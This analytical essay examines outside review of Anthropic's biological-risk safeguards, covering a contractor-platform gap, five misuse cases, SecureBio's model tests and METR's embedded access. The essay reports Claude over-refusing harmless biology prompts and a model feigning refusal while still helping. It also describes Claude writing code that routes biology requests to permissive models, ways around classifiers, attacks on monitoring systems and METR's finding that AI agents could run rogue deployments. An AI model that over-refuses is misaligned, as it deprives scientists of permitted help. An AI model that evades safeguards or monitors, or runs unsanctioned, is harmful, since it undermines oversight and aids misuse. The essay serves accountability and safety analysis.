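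These results are reassuring about obvious misuse but are weaker evidence about a careful attacker, whose messages would have looked like ordinary research and might never have been flagged. The treatment of the red-teaming transcripts is also odd, because Anthropic had named red-teaming as a job that would have given an attacker access. If the random 30 came from the flagged transcripts, staff left 348 of them unread. A malicious contractor's conversations would have been hardest to spot among the red-teaming transcripts, and a company of Anthropic's size could have read 348 more without much difficulty.

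Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That assessment is less reassuring if Mowshowitz is right that one conversation could get an attacker past a bottleneck.

#### What Anthropic changed

The classifiers were missing until April 2026, and the press accounts don't cover how the gap was fixed or whether the vendors now screen people more strictly. Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the gap was still open, and now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has therefore revised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, describes this as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the category for known chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio's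 pilot reviewed the biological section of the February report.

The size of this change is hard to tell because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic has no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". The August rating for biological risk is also "low", so the corrected ratings show no increase between the two reports, although the published ones do.

Anthropic concluded from the episode that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right concern, and thought that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there was a good chance they had gone around them without a jailbreak. Bug bounties and jailbreak tests are poor at catching this kind of failure because they usually attack a classifier that is running. Anthropic said it had disclosed the problem partly so that other developers would look for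 the same gap. When The Next Web published its account in August, no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### The five biology cases

The contractor search found no clear misuse, but in September Anthropic described five cases in which customers had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before. All five cases involved people in places where Anthropic does not offer its models.

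| Case | Work involved | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the initial requests |
| 2 | Several weeks of planning and analysis for bird flu research | Kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox | Did not block it |
| 4 | Computer design of molecules based on animal venoms | Let most of it through, by design |
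| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through, by design |

The first case is the best evidence that the classifiers work, but it also shows their limits. The blocked application led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later gave editorial help with the virus research results.

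In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. Anthropic believes the models' help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given. It sees the case as evidence that its safeguards push such users towards weaker models. That is reasonable, but it also means Anthropic was still offering models on which this work could continue for weeks.

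In the third and more worrying case, Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers didn't block it, which Anthropic attributes to the dual-use nature of the research and its stated aim of weakening a virus. Opus 5 is also the model that takes over when Fable 5's classifiers fire, so a fallback sends the user to a less capable model that has narrower restrictions and can still do substantial scientific work.

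In the last two cases, the classifiers worked as designed. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably distinguish the two, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

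None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos models. They therefore give no direct evidence about the much broader classifiers on Fable 5.

#### Why Anthropic could not establish intent

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. Research that could make a virus more dangerous can also help others recognise a natural threat early or develop a vaccine, and the requests look much the same either way. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because a capable user would hide the purpose. The researchers themselves might not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

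That left Anthropic with circumstantial evidence. In the first case, the application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the fifth, the user told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Several users also concealed their identity or location. This concealment is weak evidence, since any scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to do the same to use it, however harmless the research.

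In the fourth and fifth cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported countries, so it did not need to prove anything about weapons. It would not have had such an easy reason to act against a scientist doing the same work from a supported country.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Outsiders therefore can't check its interpretation of the cases. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could, but there is no public account of SecureBio seeing the files.

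#### How outside readers described the cases

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic never claimed. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, described in detail only the first biology case, in which the classifiers blocked the request. Readers could easily have got too favourable an impression of the classifiers as a result. The story quoted no outside expert on the biology.

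Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, gave more weight to the problem of intent. They quoted Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude. In their view, safeguards are hard to design when nobody can be sure how some AI systems will behave.

The same article cites a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would make such work possible for less skilled people and states. Anthropic's older classifiers address that danger, but the September cases mostly involved skilled scientists with state support.

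Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. He was talking about AI models in general and did not judge the five cases.

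## What SecureBio examines

An outside body can check a developer's claims about biological risk by reading its written argument, testing its models, or observing how the company works from the inside. SecureBio has reviewed a written argument for Anthropic and tested unreleased models for OpenAI. It also tests Claude models after their release. It isn't known to have inspected any company from the inside.

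### Three kinds of outside work

A reviewer of a written risk argument checks whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. The reviewer needs the full text, including passages the public can't see, and the data behind it, but might never use the model. METR did this kind of review in May for Anthropic's section on automated research.

An evaluator who tests a model chooses the questions and tasks, runs them and measures the results, and can ignore what the developer has written. The results depend heavily on which version of the model the developer provides and whether its safeguards are on. They show what the model can do and what it refuses, but not whether the company will respond sensibly.

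Inspection covers the company itself. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, identify blind spots and report incidents. Nobody can learn these things by questioning a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

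| Kind of work by SecureBio | For or on Anthropic | For or on other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a written risk argument | February 2026 Risk Report (pilot); August 2026 Risk Report (reported, under way) | None known |
| Testing a model before release | None known | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Testing a model after release | Repeated refusal tests; comparison scores on other tests | Repeated refusal tests on models from nine developers |
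| Inspecting how a company operates | None known | None known |

The table leaves out the tests that SecureBio builds and Anthropic runs. Anthropic picks the model version for these tests and decides what score counts as notable.

SecureBio could have tested a Claude model privately, although no such test is known. It says it will continue to publish its own reports on pre-release assessments "when necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity", which leaves room for work that it never publishes. But Anthropic had good reason to mention a private test when it published its verdict on Mythos 5.1, and it didn't.

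### The pilot review of the February Risk Report

The pilot that SecureBio published in July 2026 is the only known completed outside review of Anthropic's argument about biological risk. Anthropic's February Risk Report has two chapters on the subject, one about known chemical and biological weapons and one about novel ones. In the chapter on novel weapons, Anthropic describes the threat, the models concerned, what they can do, how people use them and the safeguards, then assesses the overall risk. The chapter on known weapons includes a section of evidence on how available universal jailbreaks are and how Anthropic deals with them.

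The chapter on novel weapons is about seven pages long, while SecureBio received 110 pages of additional material. Some of that material must have concerned known weapons, but public readers still see only a small part of what SecureBio saw.

Anthropic's argument gives some idea of what SecureBio had to judge, though this is inference. For novel weapons, Anthropic relied partly on its view that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors. A reviewer would want the raw results behind that view, the notes of the experts who tested the model, and Anthropic's reasons for discounting any contrary evidence. For known weapons, the model's ability matters less, because Anthropic already assumes that its models may be able to help. There it is more useful to ask how many jailbreaks people found, how much each one unlocked, and how long it kept working. Anthropic can't publish much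 of this without helping the next attacker, so a reviewer bound by confidentiality can add more here than anywhere else.

The critics who agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, but wanted outsiders to check it, recommended reviews like the pilot for major releases. They described SecureBio's access but did not report whether SecureBio accepted Anthropic's claims or how Anthropic replied.

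The pilot was already out of date when it was published. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model in February, but by April the company had published a system card for the stronger Mythos Preview. Any review of a periodic report has this problem, including the review of the August report. No result from that review is known to have been published by early December. SecureBio's publications about Claude since 15 October are based on its own tests.

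### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical work in a virology laboratory. In its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio says the test focuses on troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Some of the knowledge tested is tacit, meaning that people learn it in the lab and seldom write it down. A model has to select every correct answer to a question, so lucky guesses are rare.

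SecureBio chose methods that legitimate virologists use and that could also help an attacker. It left out overtly hazardous material, as well as general molecular biology, which would have made the test too broad. The score therefore measures danger only indirectly. SecureBio's reasoning is close to Anthropic's. Anthropic argues on its Frontier Red Team page that a website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar process, but a sufficiently advanced model could act as an assistant and pass on tacit knowledge.

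Human experts do badly on the test. Anthropic uses 22.1% as the experts' average score, and SecureBio's latest chart shows 21.6%. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, so the average combines many partial attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 52% and became the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. By November, OpenAI's best model scored about 61%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to that.

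Models have already outscored the experts, so the test can no longer show when a model overtakes them, but it is still useful for comparing models. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out in 2025 that benchmarks were the only biological evaluations that people could easily compare numerically over time and between companies. They found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, and that the Virology Capabilities Test was among the three most common.

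It is much less clear what a high score means for someone who wants to do harm. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio paper, discusses a controlled trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The help made no significant difference overall, but an effect was hard to detect because many people in both groups failed to complete the whole workflow, and there were signs that the models helped with some individual steps. The trial can't settle the question for today's models, which are far better, but it is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what a beginner could achieve.

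A test can also lose its value if its questions leak into a model's training data. In its principles for model assessment, SecureBio says it keeps a set of private tasks for each evaluation that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, it has probably seen the shared ones. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests, and it reports only summary scores so that they can't target particular questions. These precautions matter here because Anthropic uses SecureBio's tests to judge its own models.

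#### Why refusals make Claude hard to measure

A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered correctly, so SecureBio uses "refusal-corrected" scores, which count only the questions a model answered. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, it compared the model with Claude Opus 4 on two tests in the style of the virology test. Opus 4 refused over half of the questions about molecular biology methods and more than 90% of those about especially worrying human pathogens. On the questions it answered, Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5.

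That comparison is shaky because the few pathogen questions that Opus 4 didn't refuse may have been unusually easy or harmless. SecureBio marks such results as unreliable in its charts. The problem gets worse as Anthropic strengthens its safeguards, because an outside tester with ordinary access sees less of what the model knows. To measure a heavily protected Claude model's ability, SecureBio would need Anthropic to provide a version that doesn't refuse.

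#### Tests of longer tasks

Question-and-answer tests measure knowledge. Mueller and Donoughe write that a central aim of the team's work in 2025 was to move on to assessing whether a model "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities". To assess this, SecureBio gives models tools and multi-step tasks. One set of tasks covers protein design with specialised biological AI models, and another includes writing code for a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several of its benchmarks into an index with one score per model. The index makes the upward trend easy to see, but it can hide when a model has improved at one dangerous task while getting worse at others.

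### How SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 2 December 2026, shows how SecureBio combines these tests when a developer cooperates. The findings are about that model and its safeguards, and are not evidence of how Claude would have done.

The work took 18 days, from 26 October to 13 November. OpenAI supplied updated versions of the model on 6 November, a week after SecureBio's preliminary findings. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week in April.

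OpenAI provided the same underlying model with different safeguards, and each arrangement answers a different question.

- With all production safeguards on, SecureBio could see what a customer would get.
- With the biological classifiers off, it could see what the model refuses by itself.
- A version that SecureBio calls "railfree", with neither classifiers nor trained refusals, showed what the model can do when nothing holds it back. Anthropic's term for such a version is "helpful-only".

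OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio also checked its work against AEF-1, a standard for access, independence and transparency. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes SecureBio.

#### Capabilities

GPT-6.2 Astra's results were mixed compared with those of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's earlier model. It scored about three percentage points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test. It scored the same, about 61%, on a newer version that SecureBio designed to be harder to answer through shortcuts, which suggests that the high score reflects real knowledge. It also improved modestly on the human pathogen questions, but did worse on molecular biology and on a set of specialised questions that only a handful of people in the world could answer.

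In one longer task, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers about them. The railfree version reached between 78% and 107% of the original tools' performance. Another task tested whether the model could get past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio judged overall that the model remained highly capable, with no distinct step change in biology.

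SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand. The GPT-5.5 report describes this kind of testing in more detail. Three staff members with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with GPT-5.5. At one point it proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished. It tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail, which SecureBio thought would limit its help to novices but might still benefit experienced people. The testers reported that they didn't systematically try to jailbreak it.

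This kind of expert reading is the part of SecureBio's model tests closest to the red-teaming that Anthropic relied on for its CB-2 verdicts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* likewise concluded that another OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. Anthropic's experts found much the same weakness in Mythos 5.1. It is more plausible that the weakness is a general feature of 2026 models because two groups of experts saw it in two companies' models, but this doesn't show that it keeps Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

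#### The missing refusals

SecureBio considered its finding about trained refusals the most consequential. In the DNA screening task, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even with the classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this could reduce direct risk, but warned that the same help could work for a harmful sequence.

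The fix took about a week if the corrected version, which refused every request in the test, was among those that arrived on 6 November. Ordinary customers would not have noticed the problem, because the versions with production safeguards had blocked the task throughout. SecureBio wanted the refusals restored because someone could bypass the classifiers with a jailbreak, or a developer could turn them off for trusted users.

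The repair was quick and real, but a perfect score on the task that exposed the problem doesn't show how the updated model behaves on other dangerous tasks. By then, OpenAI also knew exactly what kind of request had caused concern.

The case is instructive for Anthropic because its contractors used models without biological classifiers for eleven months. During that time, Claude's trained refusals were presumably the main safeguard against a malicious contractor getting a useful answer. A test with the classifiers off would measure how strong those refusals were. SecureBio isn't known to have had access to a Claude model without classifiers, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it showed SecureBio any results of its own.

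### BioTIER

SecureBio uses BioTIER, a set of 542 dangerous and harmless prompts, to test whether safeguards stop the right requests, which a test of ability can't show. BioTIER's three tiers match different rules on access. SecureBio reports separate scores for the dangerous and harmless prompts because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the dangerous ones but be useless to biologists.

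| Tier | Prompts | What SecureBio recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse general users; only biosecurity specialists with extra vetting should get access |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Refuse general users; answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of expert review. The writers varied the tone, length and directness so that a model couldn't succeed by reacting to alarming words. Some of the harmless prompts ask for general or commonly known information about risky subjects, to test whether a model can tell a sensitive subject from a dangerous request.

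For the results in the paper, Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models, as a single question without tools. They counted a request blocked by the developer's filter as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models, one of them Claude Haiku 4.5, voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. All three agreed about 96% of the time. Responses with the requested substance counted as answers even if they came with warnings. This rule is sensible because SecureBio had seen GPT-5.5 announce a refusal and then supply part of the solution.

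The graders didn't check whether an answer was correct or usable, so a confident but wrong reply to a dangerous prompt counts against a model as much as a correct one. BioTIER scores therefore measure what information a model will give, and are weak evidence of how useful that information would be. The prompts are also direct questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model would refuse someone who disguises a request or spreads it over many conversations.

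#### Claude's results in the summer

Claude models were the strictest of the 52. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, and eight Claude models refused over 90%. Most other models refused far fewer, and the lowest refusal rate was 5.6%. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way after its limited release in June. That model refused 66% of the dangerous prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones.

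Anthropic had not protected all its models equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the dangerous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%. These are the two models from the bird flu case, which Anthropic presented as a success for safeguards that push such users towards weaker models. But SecureBio's figures, published two months earlier, show that the weaker models also refused the fewest prompts.

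Even the strictest Claude models shared a gap. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four best models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A total score would not have shown this, and only someone who knows the subject could have sorted the prompts finely enough to find it. A developer can act on this finding, but it isn't known whether Anthropic has.

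The strictness also led the models to refuse harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, the lowest share of any model, and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most models answered more than 98%. The two Claude models' errors were mostly on borderline prompts, so these figures don't mean that they refused a quarter of ordinary biology questions. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

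#### The change in Claude Opus 5.5

Safeguards can change after a model is released, but a system card describes them only as they were around the time of release. When SecureBio repeated the test on four models in July, Claude Opus 4.8's results on the dangerous prompts had barely changed, while the other three models' results had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. This led SecureBio to start running BioTIER regularly and to publish the results.

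Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts (about 54) on 29 October and 56.7% (about 82) on 5 November. Its refusal rate on the dangerous prompts stayed near 99%. SecureBio traced the increase in answers to changes in blocks outside the model, which means Anthropic had adjusted its classifiers and left the model's own behaviour much the same. On 9 November, in the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it had continued to reduce false alarms.

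This is the clearest finding on an Anthropic model that SecureBio has published since the October announcement, and it favors Anthropic. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's classifier in August, it gave no figure for missed dangerous requests. For Opus 5.5, BioTIER measures both missed dangerous requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, using prompts that Anthropic didn't write. On this test, at least, Anthropic eased restrictions on biologists without a noticeable increase in the number of dangerous questions answered.

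Opus 5.5 was still very restrictive in November. Its score of 56.7% was about 20 points below that of Sonnet 4.6, the most restrictive model in the summer results. Of the 24 themes among the harmless prompts, 10 are near-the-line subjects. If the prompts are spread fairly evenly over the themes, the model must have refused some ordinary biology in October, when it refused 63% of the harmless prompts. In November it refused 43%, which near-the-line prompts alone could roughly account for. SecureBio's summary figures don't show which prompts changed.

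The regular runs appear to use publicly available models, so they leave out the more permissive versions of Claude that vetted biologists get. The middle tier of BioTIER would be a natural way to check whether those versions answer the right questions and still refuse the worst ones, but SecureBio would need Anthropic to give it the same access as those biologists.

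## How SecureBio's access compares with METR's

METR now has a team working inside Anthropic, while SecureBio has read documents and sent questions. SecureBio may have had more access than that, but neither it nor Anthropic has said so. An evaluator's access determines which of Anthropic's claims it can check for itself.

### Four levels of access

An outsider with only the public documents can check whether an argument is coherent. In September, the critics of Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 worked from these documents and noticed that few experts had rated the model. But they couldn't read the experts' notes or find out whether Anthropic had run other tests without reporting them.

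An evaluator who can read the unredacted report and get answers to questions can compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public statement was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had.

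Asking questions can also reveal errors. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. Readers of the public report could not have known this. But METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five employees whose first answers implied more risk. It had no particular reason to suspect that Anthropic had pressed them, but it could not check.

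An evaluator with access to the model can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's results. SecureBio found the missing refusals in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by testing a version with the classifiers off. A written report from OpenAI would have revealed the problem only if OpenAI had already noticed it. With access to a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, SecureBio's virologists could have questioned it and compared their ratings with those of Anthropic's panel.

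Anthropic has let outsiders test a model's biological abilities before release. In 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the effectiveness of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes were government bodies, so we can't infer from this what access Anthropic would give a nonprofit.

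Model access varies a lot in quality, as Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to EconoTimes. A tester who examines only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, and a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights. The surrounding software matters for CB-2 because Anthropic says that better prompting and software reduce some of the weaknesses on which it based its verdict. An evaluator with only the model and a few days might confirm those weaknesses too easily.

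Embedded access lets an evaluator check how the company behaves. Amodei wrote in his September essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. An embedded evaluator could ask what evidence the chief executive saw before approving the verdict on Mythos 5.1, and whether anyone objected. They could also look for problems that nobody had written down. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms where the biological classifiers were off, so even an unredacted copy would probably not have led a reviewer to them.

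Embedded evaluators can also choose their own questions. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, thinks outside groups can help most by doing this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. Claims about biological risk are somewhat more precise, since CB-1 and CB-2 at least describe what a dangerous model would do. But Anthropic has no agreed score that would show a model had reached CB-2, and a reviewer who can only assess Anthropic's argument can do little to change that.

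An evaluator may get some of these kinds of access without others. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data this autumn without using the unreleased models it was studying. SecureBio has had access to OpenAI's models with every safeguard removed, but it isn't known to have worked inside OpenAI. Comparing the access an evaluator received for a particular piece of work is therefore more useful than ranking the organisations.

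### METR's place inside Anthropic

Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gives the six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, as 春夏冬 also reports. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them.

Comparing METR's access to that of the risk assessment teams is more informative than calling it "employee-like", because an ordinary employee may see very little of the evidence about catastrophic risk, whereas the risk teams need it to do their jobs. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. But because METR shares the risk teams' access, it may also start with their blind spots. Those teams presumably worked on the February report that overlooked the contractor platforms.

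In September, before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. The argument was partly about METR's independence, but also that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. The October terms don't solve the staffing or authority problems. Six people can't watch everything, and they lack the legal power to demand records that bank examiners, to whom Amodei compared them, have. Still, an evaluator can find useful things without authority, and METR has already done so with fewer people and less access.

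METR built up to this arrangement over several years. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a March 2023 test of an early Claude model and later tests that METR ran in partnership with Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR (2026) reviewed a similar argument about Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again with access to the unredacted text and other materials.

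According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported this work the same month. The biological equivalent would be for Anthropic to let a SecureBio employee attack its classifiers with inside knowledge of how they work. Neither SecureBio nor Anthropic has reported such an exercise.

METR then published its first Frontier Risk Report, a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information, such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without any human knowing. METR could hardly have reached this conclusion from public models,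 since the companies were using stronger ones internally.

METR began by testing models, then moved on to private documents and monitoring systems, and now has a place inside Anthropic. SecureBio could eventually get one too, but Anthropic hasn't promised that it will.

### The November assessment

METR's most detailed published work on Anthropic is its assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the main evidence as internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. Brinsa adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

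This assessment was probably not the first product of the embedded team. METR began work two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. The assessment is better evidence of what METR could do with plenty of data and interviews than of what six people with standing access can find, which is still largely unknown.

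Most of the METR team judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), opens with the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The qualification about well-specified tasks is important because much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers, and research also involves deciding which problems to work on.

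The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, these scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR wrote that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

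"About twice" is therefore a judgement based on the benchmarks and other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the best of that other evidence. But outsiders can still follow one way the access helped. METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could put models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The released models alone would have left out the most recent part of the trend, where the newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

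METR also looked for the cause of the speedup and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher described trying many more ideas now that AI can do the day or two of work that each used to take. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, so METR could not have settled the question by asking the company.

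In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own estimate was about two times. The polls are a poor measure of overall speedup because people can finish their own tasks much sooner and still have to wait for a training run.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

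### The reviews of the Risk Reports

METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report within about two weeks, with very different access for each. For its review of the misalignment chapter, published on 20 October, METR used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call this work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic's 15 October announcement and did not have the access described there.

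METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, alongside the long assessment, and METR could use the same evidence for both. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

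METR's review of the February report was much more limited. It began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the report. The supplement contained an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from the staff survey. They could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had supplied five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR sent a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

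METR could use this material to find weaknesses in the argument. The lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "<50%", which can't support a claim that the risk is very low. METR also objected that the survey told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a capability in or out. And it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

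But METR could not fill these gaps from the material it had. It called the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use, had given no sign that the model could automate research. By November, METR had enough internal data to make its own estimate of the speedup, which is a different task from assessing Anthropic's argument.

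METR's doubts about the survey also apply to biology. Its earlier experiments had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI helps them, and Anthropic's team exercises rely partly on such judgements. A reviewer of biological risk who shared this scepticism would want a comparison group that worked without the model, but couldn't create one just by reading documents.

### What SecureBio is known to have had

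SecureBio's pilot was more like METR's February review than anything METR has done since. Both covered part of the same Risk Report and took around two months. If anything, SecureBio received more written material than METR did at that stage, including 110 pages beyond the unredacted report. Page counts are a crude measure, though, since 110 pages of raw expert notes would be much more useful than 110 pages of procedures.

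Much less is known about the rest of SecureBio's access. Neither organisation has said who worked on the pilot or how many people were involved. It isn't known whether they questioned Anthropic's biologists directly or sent written questions through one contact. No account mentions an office, a company laptop or a Claude model with its safeguards off. Even the documents and timetable are undisclosed for the current review of the August report. SecureBio may have received the same kind of package as in the pilot, but this is a guess based on the similarity of the task.

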